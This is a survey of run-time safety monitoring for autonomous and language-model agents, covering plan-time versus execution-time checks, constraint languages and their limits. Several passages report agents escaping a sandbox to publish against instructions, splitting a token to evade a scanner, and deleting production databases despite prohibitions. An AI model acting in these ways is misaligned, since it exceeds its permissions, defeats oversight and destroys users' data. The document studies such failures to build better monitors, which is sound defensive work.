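# Checking autonomous agents against safety constraints while they act

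## Plans, executions and the two times at which safety can be checked

Run-time safety checking tests an autonomous agent's behaviour against fixed safety conditions while the agent is acting. Engineers can also inspect a plan before the agent starts, or audit its behaviour after it finishes. They check at run time because the world can change after an action is approved but before the agent takes it, and because the agent may depart from the plan its overseers approved.

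The problem is about as old as robot planning. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a program that carried out plans on the Stanford Research Institute's robot. A separate program, STRIPS, composed those plans as sequences of actions. This split raises the question of what the executing program should do when the world no longer matches the plan. The same question now arises for agents built on language models, which send email, move money and edit files. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a fast-growing body of work on monitors that inspect these agents' actions before they are carried out. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, traces incidents to agents' real-time actions, because agents act directly through digital tools.

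### Terms

An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. An action is anything the agent does that reads or changes the world outside it, such as grasping an object, making a payment or deleting a file. Many current agents consist of a large language model (a program trained to produce text) and a set of tools (functions the model can call). Each action of such an agent is a tool call.

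The state of the world is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, such as which files exist and how full the disk is. An agent works from a world model, which represents the possible states and what moves the world from one to another. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, writes the predictive part of such a model as a function, s′ = γ(s, a), which returns the state s′ that should follow when action a is taken in state s. A planner applies this function repeatedly and searches the predicted states for one that meets the goal. The resulting plan is a set of intended actions, with their order and any conditions for choosing among them.

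A trace records what an agent has already done. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a list of each tool the agent called, the arguments it passed and the result. The system described in the paper checks tool-calling agents both before and during execution.

A constraint is a condition on states, or on sequences of actions, that the agent must not break whatever its goal. A monitor is the component that compares the agent's behaviour with the constraints. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They argue for at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive, because a trace that has broken no rule so far may still break one later. A gate is a monitor that can also block or replace an action before it takes effect.

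### The disk and the missing backup

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent succeeds, but a later inspection shows that it deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. They proposed a planner that checks for such harm before execution, assuming that only the agent changes the world. The version of this example below drops that assumption.

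Suppose an agent must reduce the space used on a 1,000-gigabyte disk from 940 gigabytes to below 900, without deleting any file that has no backup. Expressed as a condition on states, the constraint is that every file present at the start either has a backup or is still on the disk. The agent finds a 60-gigabyte archive of old results and checks the backup server's catalogue, which lists a copy. It plans to delete the archive and measure the disk again. The world model predicts that 880 gigabytes will be in use and that a copy of the archive will survive. An inspector, who may be a person or a program, compares the plan with the constraint and approves it.

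Before the deletion runs, the backup server starts a routine job that purges old copies. The job has no connection with the agent.

| Time | Event | Archive on disk | Backup copy | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent finds the copy in the catalogue and forms its plan | yes | yes | holds |
| 14:02 | Inspector approves the plan | yes | yes | holds |
| 14:05 | Backup server purges old copies | yes | no | holds |
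| 14:06 | Agent deletes the archive | no | no | broken |

The purge in the 14:05 row violates no safety constraint, since the archive is still on the disk, but it changes the effect of the agent's next action. An alarm that responds only to states that violate a constraint would therefore not go off until 14:06, when the data no longer exists anywhere.

The plan-time check, made at 14:02, uses the plan, the world model and the catalogue reading from 14:00, and its verdict follows correctly from them. A stricter inspection or a mathematical proof would have given the same verdict, because both would have relied on the premise that the copy lasts until the deletion. Even a second look at the catalogue at 14:02 would have found the copy in place. If the world model had included the purge job, the planner could have ordered a new backup or chosen another file. But a better model helps only with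 causes of change that somebody has thought to include.

A run-time check of the proposed deletion at 14:06 queries the catalogue again and finds no copy. If the monitor is a gate, it blocks the deletion and the archive survives. The new query is essential because a monitor can run during execution and still rely on old information. He and colleagues give an airline rule that allows a cancellation only after a call on the same reservation has confirmed that no flight has been flown. The matching rule for the disk would allow a deletion only after a lookup has found a copy. The trace contains such a lookup from six minutes earlier, so a monitor that tested only the trace would allow the deletion.

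A run-time check can also come just after an action. In the example, this check would be too late to save the archive, but if the plan went on to delete forty more files, the check could stop the agent before it deleted them.

A review after the event has the most evidence but leaves the fewest ways to respond. By comparing the agent's trace with the backup server's log, an investigator can establish that the purge came before the deletion and have the purge job changed. The order matters because if the purge had come at 14:07, the archive would still be lost, but the agent would have deleted a file that had a backup at the time. The agent's trace alone is not enough to establish the order, since in both cases it shows a successful lookup followed by a deletion and looks compliant. Leucker and Schallhart call the analysis of recorded executions offline monitoring and the analysis of an execution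 in progress online monitoring. For language-model agents, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that diagnosis after the event frequently misses the chance to flag a risk while it unfolds, because the danger often builds up in intermediate steps long before it shows in the outcome.

### Testing predictions and testing events

Safety can be checked at plan time, against predictions, or at run time, against what is happening. Wallace (2005) made this distinction in *S-Assess*, where he classified monitoring methods by when they operate. Execution-time monitoring takes place just before or just after the agent acts or selects a new goal.

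The difference has a compact mathematical form. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of all executions that satisfy a constraint φ. Model checking, an automatic method for examining a system before it runs, asks whether every execution that a model M allows belongs to that set. A run-time monitor asks whether one observed execution w belongs to it:

- before execution: executions(M) ⊆ ⟦φ⟧
- during execution: w ∈ ⟦φ⟧

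Leucker and Schallhart point out that the run-time question is usually easier to compute because it concerns a single sequence of events. It also needs no model of the system, so it can be used on software whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. However, it gives no information about executions that have not occurred. A positive answer to the question about M covers every branch of the plan, including those the agent will never take, but it applies to the real system only as far as M resembles that system. Proofs of correctness may depend on assumptions about the environment, which Leucker and Schallhart say should be checked at run time. In the disk example, the assumption is that the copy still exists, which one query can test.

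Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) accept this limit in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. They argue that nobody can ever have a precise model of the real world, so they propose to verify an agent's choices given the information it has, but not the outcomes of those choices. Their method would show that an agent never deliberately picks an option that its information marks as unsafe. This is useful because it separates an agent that ignores a known danger from one that acts on false information. But the disk agent would pass this check even though the archive would be lost.

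How much this matters depends on what else is moving in the agent's surroundings. Plain execution is good enough in Nau's example of a warehouse where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor to fetch shelving units, because the designers engineered the building so that actions turn out as predicted. For robots in less controlled settings, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists slipping objects, people entering the work area and sensor failures among the changes that plan checks cannot anticipate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) adds noisy observations and uncertainty about physical contact.

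Wallace gives another reason for checking during execution, which applies even if the world does not change. Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so an inspector never has a complete plan to approve in advance.

### The gap in tool-calling agents

A problem much like that of the purged backup arises in business software. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) describe an insurance agent allowed to settle claims of less than $5,000 on its own. The agent approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which only a senior reviewer may approve. The agent's approval was valid when given, and it is still in the payment system. They propose a controller that records the facts each approval depends on, cancels the permission to act when one of them changes, and checks again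 immediately before payment.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on a scripted replay of 42 cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held 14 of the actions before they took effect and arranged compensation for one that had already gone through. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but cannot rank it against other run-time checks, as Bhadane and colleagues say. Two of the four authors also have addresses at a company called Runctrl, which may have a commercial interest in the idea.

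Computer security has an older name for this kind of gap, time-of-check to time-of-use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in an existing set of test tasks for language-model agents, covering banking, travel, messaging and office work. They took the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and checked by hand whether an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. They found such an assumption in 56 of them. This is a count of tasks where the weakness could cause harm, not of cases where it did, and it excludes single-call tasks, which cannot have the weakness. Still, it suggests that agents normally read first and act later.

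In the messaging tasks, the two calls were an average of 1.70 seconds apart. A nightly purge would seldom fall in that gap, but an attacker might be able to time a change to do so. Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap to 0.07 seconds by combining the two calls into one tool. A run-time check has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the copy could disappear between the monitor's query and the deletion. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require that no relevant change can occur between the final check and the action.

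Even when the environment does not change, an agent can violate constraints after its plan has been checked. He and colleagues verify a plan with an automated prover before the agent calls any tool, but they keep a monitor afterwards because the prover may leave some constraints unverified within its allotted attempts, and the language model that executes the plan may not follow it. They tested this approach on 50 airline-service tasks. With plans but no verification or monitor, agents built on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash committed 13 and 27 violations, respectively. Verifying the plans reduced the counts only to 10 and 24. In the full system, which adds a library of ready-made sub-plans and a gate on every tool call, both fell to zero. That zero is close to guaranteed because the gate enforces the same formulas that the experiment uses to count violations, so the violations that remained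 after verification are more informative.

The plan-time check in that system can still catch violations that a gate cannot prevent. One constraint in another of their test sets requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. A gate can block a write, but it cannot make the agent perform a read the agent never proposes. The plan-time check can establish, before the first tool call, that every successful path through the plan includes the read.

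## What a check on the plan guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Weld and Etzioni designed a planner that tests every action against the user's safety constraints before adding it to a plan. If the world behaves as the planner's model predicts, the finished plan cannot break a constraint. This holds for every order of actions the plan permits.

Weld and Etzioni considered more general designs but found that they took too much computation or were too rigid. A utility function, which scores each state of the world, could represent harm as a low score. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Using a general logic of time to prove that each action is harmless was also intractable. Engineers could tune a simple reactive agent to behave safely, but they would have to repeat the work for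 every goal and every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore let users describe harm with only two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, which a planner can test quickly.

### Dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint protects conditions that hold when the agent receives its command. For the disk, Weld and Etzioni wrote:

- dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

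The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. Each file must therefore have a copy on tape or still exist as a file. To define the constraint exactly, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's j-th action. Let Cθ be the condition C with particular objects, such as the 60-gigabyte archive, in place of its variables. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every choice of objects and every j from 1 to n:

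- if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left implies the statement on its right. So if an instance of the condition is true at the start, it must also be true after every action.

A dont-disturb constraint does not require the agent to repair existing violations. If the constraint is that other users cannot read a person's files, and one file is already readable, the agent may leave it readable but may not expose another. Ordinary constraints on behaviour can contradict one another, and no algorithm can detect every such contradiction, but dont-disturb constraints are always compatible because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

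A restore constraint applies only at the end of the plan. An agent under restore(compressed(f)) may unpack old mail files to search them, but it should pack them again before it finishes. With G as the user's goal and Wₙ as the world after the last action, the definition is:

- if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the second half excuses the agent where the goal itself contradicts the constraint.

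Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and the goal above restore. An agent must therefore refuse a command to free disk space if the only way is to destroy files that have no copy, but it should obey a command even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner relies on the function violation(E, C), which takes one effect E of a proposed action and one constraint C. It returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never does. Otherwise it returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For the effect ¬P and the constraint P ∨ Q, it returns ¬Q, because making P false breaks the constraint only when Q is also false.

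Suppose the planner is considering deleting the archive. The deletion has the effect ¬isa(archive, file), and the test returns ¬written.to.tape(archive), which means the deletion is harmful exactly when no tape copy exists. Whenever the test returns anything other than "false", the planner must apply one of four repairs.

The planner can disavow the threat if the effect was already true when the command arrived. That does not work for deleting the archive, which existed then, but it would work for deleting a scratch file that the agent created while carrying out the command.

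The planner can confront the threat if the effect occurs only under some condition. Plain deletion is unconditional, so this repair fails too. But suppose the planner were considering a clean-up script that deletes only files marked as temporary, and the archive had that mark. The planner could then add a step to remove the mark before the script runs.

The planner can evade the threat by making sure the harmful condition is false after the action. For the archive, this means a tape copy must exist after the deletion. The planner uses goal regression, which works backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand. Deleting a file from the disk does not create a tape copy, so the copy must exist before the deletion. If it does not, the planner adds a step that writes the archive to tape.

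Failing all these, the planner must refuse to add the deletion and look for another way to free the space.

| Repair | When it is available | What the planner does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action unchanged | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect depends on a condition S | Makes S false before the action | Proportional to the size of S |
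| Evade | The planner can make the harmful condition false | Ensures that it is false after the action | One regression through the action |
| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and backtracks | Constant |

The violation test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint, written in a standard form. The deletion has one such statement and the constraint has two, so the test takes very little time. The test can be too cautious before the planner has selected which file an action will apply to. Any resulting plan is still safe, but the planner may miss a usable plan. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

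Searching for a safe plan can take far more computation than testing one action. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options, which sometimes speeds the search. In other cases the planner has to search much deeper, or the search never ends.

Restore constraints need a second phase of planning. Once the planner has a safe plan for the goal, it tests the plan's actions again and adds a clean-up goal for each mess they would leave. It drops any clean-up goal that it cannot achieve. The procedure is therefore more lenient than the formal definition, which allows a mess to remain only if the goal contradicts the constraint. In the first phase, the planner may also choose an action that leaves a mess it cannot clean up, even when another action would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, which they attributed partly to most actions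 in software and in kitchens being reversible.

### Breaking the assumptions

The guarantee depends on the standard assumptions of planning research at the time. Researchers assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and that only the agent changes the world. They also assumed that each action is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects, and that its description lists every fact it changes. Weld and Etzioni singled out the static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to weaken. The disk example shows what happens when each one fails.

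Suppose the catalogue lists a tape copy of the archive, but the tape is blank. The planner's W₀ then contains a false statement. Goal regression finds that the required copy already exists, so the planner adds no backup step, and the deletion destroys the only copy. Incomplete information has a similar result. If the archive is a folder and the agent's listing omits one of the files inside, the planner never tests the constraint for that file, and deleting the folder destroys the file.

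Coding agents have made mistakes of this kind. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a handful of reports that the GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, the model tried to change the HOME setting, which normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The users had given the agent full access to the machine, with no automatic review of its actions. A plan-time check that relied on the agent's wrong location for HOME would have approved the deletion as the removal of temporary files.

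The purge of the backup server showed how an outside change can defeat a correct plan. This can happen even when the agent evades the threat. If the agent writes a new tape copy at 14:03 and someone else reuses the tape at 14:05, the deletion at 14:06 still destroys the last copy.

Changes the agent didn't make also expose a gap in the definition of dont-disturb. Suppose a colleague saves a report into the archive folder at 14:03. At the start, the report neither existed as a file nor had a tape copy, so the protected condition was false for it. The agent can therefore delete the folder and destroy the report without formally violating the constraint. This gap is harmless when only the agent changes the world, because any new file is then the agent's own.

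A repaired plan can also fail when an action has unpredictable effects. If the tape fills up after 40 of the archive's 60 gigabytes but the copying program reports success, the agent goes on to delete the archive and 20 gigabytes are lost. Data can also be lost when an action works as intended but its description is incomplete. On a system that mirrors deletions to the backup server, removing the archive from the disk also removes the copy. A planner whose description of "delete" mentions only the disk would find the copy in place and approve the deletion.

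### The general case for checking during execution

Wallace observed that Weld and Etzioni's system cannot ensure that the agent still respects its constraints during execution. Wallace started from the opposite premise, that the agent's knowledge is inadequate for its task, and asked how to keep its behaviour acceptable anyway.

Errors enter an agent when people specify what it should do and when they program it. Wallace illustrates specification errors with TacAir-Soar, a project to build agents that fly military aircraft in training simulations. Expert pilots know best how to fly, but they cannot fully put that knowledge into words. Programming mistakes are also almost certain in a system with many thousands of lines of code. Developers look for both kinds of error by running the agent through test scenarios, but most tasks of any complexity have far too many possible states to test, perhaps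 infinitely many. OpenAI likewise concedes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of trouble with one of its own models, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Some errors will therefore remain when the agent goes into use.

Even an agent free of programming errors can cause harm if its world model is wrong or if something else changes the world, as the disk examples show. Agents that decide one action at a time have no complete plan to inspect. If an agent does have a plan, an outside inspector depends on the agent to disclose it, and Wallace calls plan-time inspection useless if the agent cannot be trusted to do so. The agent may also do something its overseers never approved.

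### An upload against instructions

OpenAI describes a case of this involving a model it built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a training method that gave a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit their results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules.

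OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to block external access. Earlier models had given up on the submission when the sandbox blocked them. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

A plan to train a model and report the result on Slack would have passed any reasonable inspection. The violation began when the model met a conflicting instruction and kept looking for a way past the barrier, so only a check made during the work could have caught it. The incident is therefore good evidence that approving the task in advance is not enough. It is weaker evidence that blocking actions during execution is enough, because the sandbox was a run-time control and it failed.

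OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like this one. Among other changes, it trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It published no counts, and the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replays. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it could run.

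Other failures leave people no time to intervene. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. Its instructions forbade destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked for them. According to the company's chief executive, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, adds that the backups were also lost and the company had a 30-hour outage. A person watching a log could have done little in nine seconds, but a gate on the delete command could have stopped the agent before the first deletion.

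### Objections to run-time checking

Wallace concedes that a correctly engineered agent would need no monitor, because its own preferences would already lead it to respect its constraints. That is a reason to repair the agent instead of surrounding it with checks, but testing cannot establish that an agent is correct, so developers cannot know when it is safe to leave the monitor out. In a changing world, even a correct agent would need run-time checks of its own. A correct disk agent, for example, would look for the tape copy again just before deleting the archive.

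In Wallace's own experiment, a monitor made up for a bad agent, but only on a tiny task. The simulated agent had one goal, to get, prepare and eat food, and could propose its six possible actions in any order, however senseless. Wallace ran it 50 times under each of six sets of constraints, and the monitor kept it within them every time. However, the constraints described how to perform the task, and one set fixed the order of all the actions, so the monitor contained much of the knowledge that the agent lacked.

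The objection is stronger when an agent works around its restrictions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what had happened, but argued that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its motivation to make them, so more capable models would find gaps that nobody had thought to close. OpenAI also retrained the model, but thezvi doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause, since the model was looking for a way out of its sandbox. A blocked attempt is evidence of a fault in the agent, and developers who treat the block as a repair will leave that fault in place. The monitor is still needed, because without it the same attempts would succeed.

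A second objection is that a monitor also needs a correct specification, so the people who write its constraints can repeat the mistakes of the people who built the agent. Wallace replies that testers can recognise errors only because they already have some standard of correct behaviour in mind. The monitor's version of that standard must also be simpler than the agent's own knowledge, or validating the monitor raises the same problem as validating the agent. The disk constraint is simple enough, at one line long, but a monitor that enforced it exactly as written would let the agent delete the colleague's report.

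Recent evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how researchers specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of instructions in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases when translating them from ordinary English into a formal planning language. This result may not carry over to short safety rules that an expert has reviewed. However, a wrong translation can still be grammatically valid, in which case a monitor will enforce it just as it would a correct one.

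But a plan-time check depends on its constraints in the same way. Weld and Etzioni's planner takes dont-disturb constraints as given and does not guarantee that they describe the harm the user had in mind. The objection therefore does not favour checking plans over checking actions, though it is a reason to take care over constraints in both. Run-time checking can also expose some faulty constraints, for example when a monitor keeps blocking an action that everyone involved considers harmless.

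The hardest objection to answer is that checking one action at a time does not predict where a series of actions will lead. In an example from OpenAI, a scanner blocked its model from using an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them again when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the scanned text. Each step could look acceptable even though the result was not. A monitor that records the whole run can detect such a pattern, which is why OpenAI began to monitor entire runs. But the monitor examines only what the agent has already done, and a harmful sequence may become recognisable only near its end.

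Blocking unsafe steps also does not ensure a good outcome. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The safeguards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main conclusions their lowest rating for certainty. The result is plausible, though, because rejecting an action does not give the agent a safe alternative. According to the survey, current run-time methods guarantee safety only for single steps or short stretches of behaviour.

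Sometimes every option left to an agent breaks a constraint. Weld and Etzioni's other example was a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Suppose a more careful robot must never leave an open hole in a road that carries traffic, and must reopen the road by six in the morning. It closes the road and cuts away the broken surface, and a monitor detects no violation in either action. Then the robot discovers that the depot has no asphalt. Reopening the road on time would now break the first constraint, and keeping it closed would break the second. The monitor can report the problem, but it is too late to prevent it. A plan-time check that included the depot's stock could have rejected the job before work began, as long as the stock record was correct.

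## Writing constraints that can be tested during execution

A monitor can test a constraint only if someone has stated it in terms of things the monitor can observe. A person can understand "Do not delete anything irreplaceable", but a program cannot evaluate it. An engineer has to choose the event that prompts the check (a call to the delete tool), the data the monitor reads (the file's path and the backup catalogue) and the result that counts as a violation (no copy listed). These choices change the rule a little, because "irreplaceable" now means "not listed in the backup catalogue". A file whose only listed backup is on a damaged tape would therefore count as safe to delete.

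The engineer also has to decide what happens when data is missing. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, distinguish prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until a condition holds. Suppose an agent tries to delete a file while the backup server is not responding. A rule against deleting files known to have no copy allows the deletion, because nothing has established that the copy is missing, while a rule that requires a confirmed copy blocks it. Yu and colleagues' compiler, which turns written policies into rules for a gate, favours preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

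### Constraints on states and on sequences

A state constraint forbids certain conditions of the world, however they came about. Examples are Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints and a rule that the disk must never be more than 95 per cent full. A monitor can test the disk rule with one reading. A sequence constraint restricts the order of events, such as a rule that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens the customer's account. The monitor needs the trace to test this rule, because an open account looks the same whether or not the agent confirmed the identity first.

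Wallace argued that state constraints are not enough for agents that imitate human experts. The simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar help train real ones, so it matters which goals they pursue and in what order, and a list of forbidden states does not specify either.

Wallace set three demands on any model of correct behaviour. Simplicity means that the model must be easier to understand than the agent's own knowledge, or its writers will probably introduce new errors. Constructibility means that engineers must be able to build the model even when the expert cannot put the rules into words. Wallace therefore limited the model to data that a program can collect by observing experts. Efficacy means that the model must still let the monitor detect and prevent the errors that matter. Efficacy can conflict with the other two, because a detail left out for simplicity may be the one that separates correct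 behaviour from incorrect.

To balance them, Wallace used a hierarchical behaviour representation, adapted from earlier work with Laird. It is a tree in which each internal node is a goal and each leaf is a basic action. The children of a goal are the subgoals or actions relevant to achieving it. Each node is labelled Always or Sometimes, depending on whether the agent must take that step every time it pursues the parent goal. Arrows between children of the same goal fix their order.

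In Wallace's example, the constraint tree has a goal, Engage-Enemy, with two subgoals, Destroy-Lead and Destroy-Wingman, and an arrow showing that Destroy-Lead comes first. While the agent flies, the monitor builds a second tree of what the agent has done so far. If the agent has destroyed the lead aircraft and is choosing between destroying the wingman and returning home, the monitor adds each option to the second tree and compares the result with the constraint tree. Destroy-Wingman fits, but the monitor rejects Return-Home because it has no matching node under Engage-Enemy. The comparison is quick because it involves only the proposed step and its siblings.

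A program can build such a tree from annotated recordings of experts. But the tree contains only the steps, their order and whether they are compulsory, so it cannot limit the size of a payment or require that a backup lookup be for the same file as the deletion. Rules for tool-calling agents often depend on such details.

### Rules for tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. Their introductory example is an assistant that a user asks to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other people called Bob. The rule is:

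- trigger: Transfer
- check: !is_to_family_member
- enforce: user_inspection

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the monitor tests whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also trigger a rule. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider.

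The quality of the rule depends largely on "is_to_family_member", a short program that returns true or false. A rule for a household robot, for instance, stops it from pouring liquid onto anything except listed items that may get wet, such as houseplants. In tests, this rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios.

Wang and colleagues wrote their first rules by hand, using the risk descriptions in existing test sets. Without the rules, the robot carried out as many as 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A driving system complied with the rules in all eight scenarios designed to make it break traffic laws. Wang and colleagues report that the rules for a coding agent caught over 90 per cent of risky programs. Of the 333 programs flagged, they judged 58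 harmless on inspection. Evaluating the conditions took a few milliseconds. These are good results for known risks, but they are weaker evidence of how well the rules would handle risks that nobody had described to the rule writers.

An AgentSpec condition can read the trace, but the language has no built-in way to express that one event must come before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a language designed for such rules. In one of the paper's tests, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent opened the order without first confirming the customer's identity, even though a second language model was checking its behaviour against the policy. The corresponding Agent-C rule allows the agent to open an order only after an identity lookup has succeeded and returned that order's owner.

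The backup rule has the same shape. Agent-C translates its rules into first-order logic, whose variables can stand for particular times, files or customers. In that notation the backup rule is:

- ∀t: tool(t) = delete ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = lookup ∧ file(t′) = file(t) ∧ result(t′) = found

In words, the agent may delete a file only if it has already called the lookup tool on that file and found a copy. Without the condition file(t′) = file(t), one successful lookup would allow the agent to delete any file afterward.

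A trace can be out of date, as in the purged backup example, so Agent-C can also query the tools' current state when the agent proposes a call. It does this to check that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state their monitor reads, so their guarantee would not cover a backup purged between the query and the deletion.

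Combining "before" rules can also forbid more than their writer intended, as Kamath and colleagues warn. Suppose an engineer wants a lookup and then a test restoration before any deletion. If one rule requires a restoration before a deletion and another requires a lookup before a restoration, the agent can't run a test restoration without a lookup even when it doesn't intend to delete anything.

In tests on simulated airline and retail customer service, agents using Agent-C complied with the policy in every run. The method guarantees this if the rules are right, so its effect on useful work is more informative. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share completed correctly and within policy from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent for the much weaker Qwen3-32B. Agent-C blocks a bad call and makes the model generate another, so these gains do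 not carry over to a gate that only blocks calls.

Engineers can write constraints on the agent's surroundings in the same way. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, discuss a cruise-control program that was verified in advance on the assumption that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time. They use one description of such assumptions to generate both the model for the advance verification and a monitor that detects when the real environment departs from that model.

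### Drafting rules from policy documents

Most organisations already have their rules in ordinary prose, and a language model can draft formal versions. Dantas and colleagues found low accuracy in one benchmark of such translations, which is a reason for caution. Yu and colleagues studied the errors in more detail.

The compiler splits a policy into clauses. For each clause, a language model proposes a condition from a fixed list and the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps only what a majority of the attempts agree on. An ordinary program also checks each proposal against the available tools and their arguments. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. The defective rules all named real tools but could not have worked as written.

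One clause required the retail agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools themselves, so no user could have logged in. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting the login tools. In the airline rules, the model required confirmation for eight tools that only read or calculate, so customers would have had to approve a flight status check.

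These tests do not compare the rule with the policy text, so they cannot detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations the agent had completed successfully. Replay can find rules that are too strict, but a rule that never blocks anything would pass.

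The finished rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separately written version of the policy, which makes the result stronger evidence than testing a gate against its own rules.

Other systems rely on people to approve the drafts. In *ActGov* (2026), the language model may only propose rules. Formal checks then search for gaps and conflicts, and administrators review the rules before deployment. Records of harmless tasks help identify rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks help identify missing ones. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), security engineers reviewed policies drafted for two applications and deployed them after minimal changes. Kamath and colleagues found that, on their ordinary retail tasks, rules written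 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same compliance and task success as their own, but they tested only one agent model.

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the rules are correct if the reviewer has only read them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios written by independent people, and mutation tests, in which engineers introduce small errors to see whether the other tests catch them.

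### Safety, liveness and undecided verdicts

Even a correct rule may be impossible to check while the agent is running. Monitoring theory classifies constraints by when a violation becomes certain, and it uses "safety" in a narrower sense than usual. A constraint is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which no later event can bring the execution back into compliance. "Never delete the last copy of a file" is a safety property because the violation is permanent once the copy is gone.

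A constraint is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The agent eventually files a report" is a liveness property because an agent that has not filed one still can.

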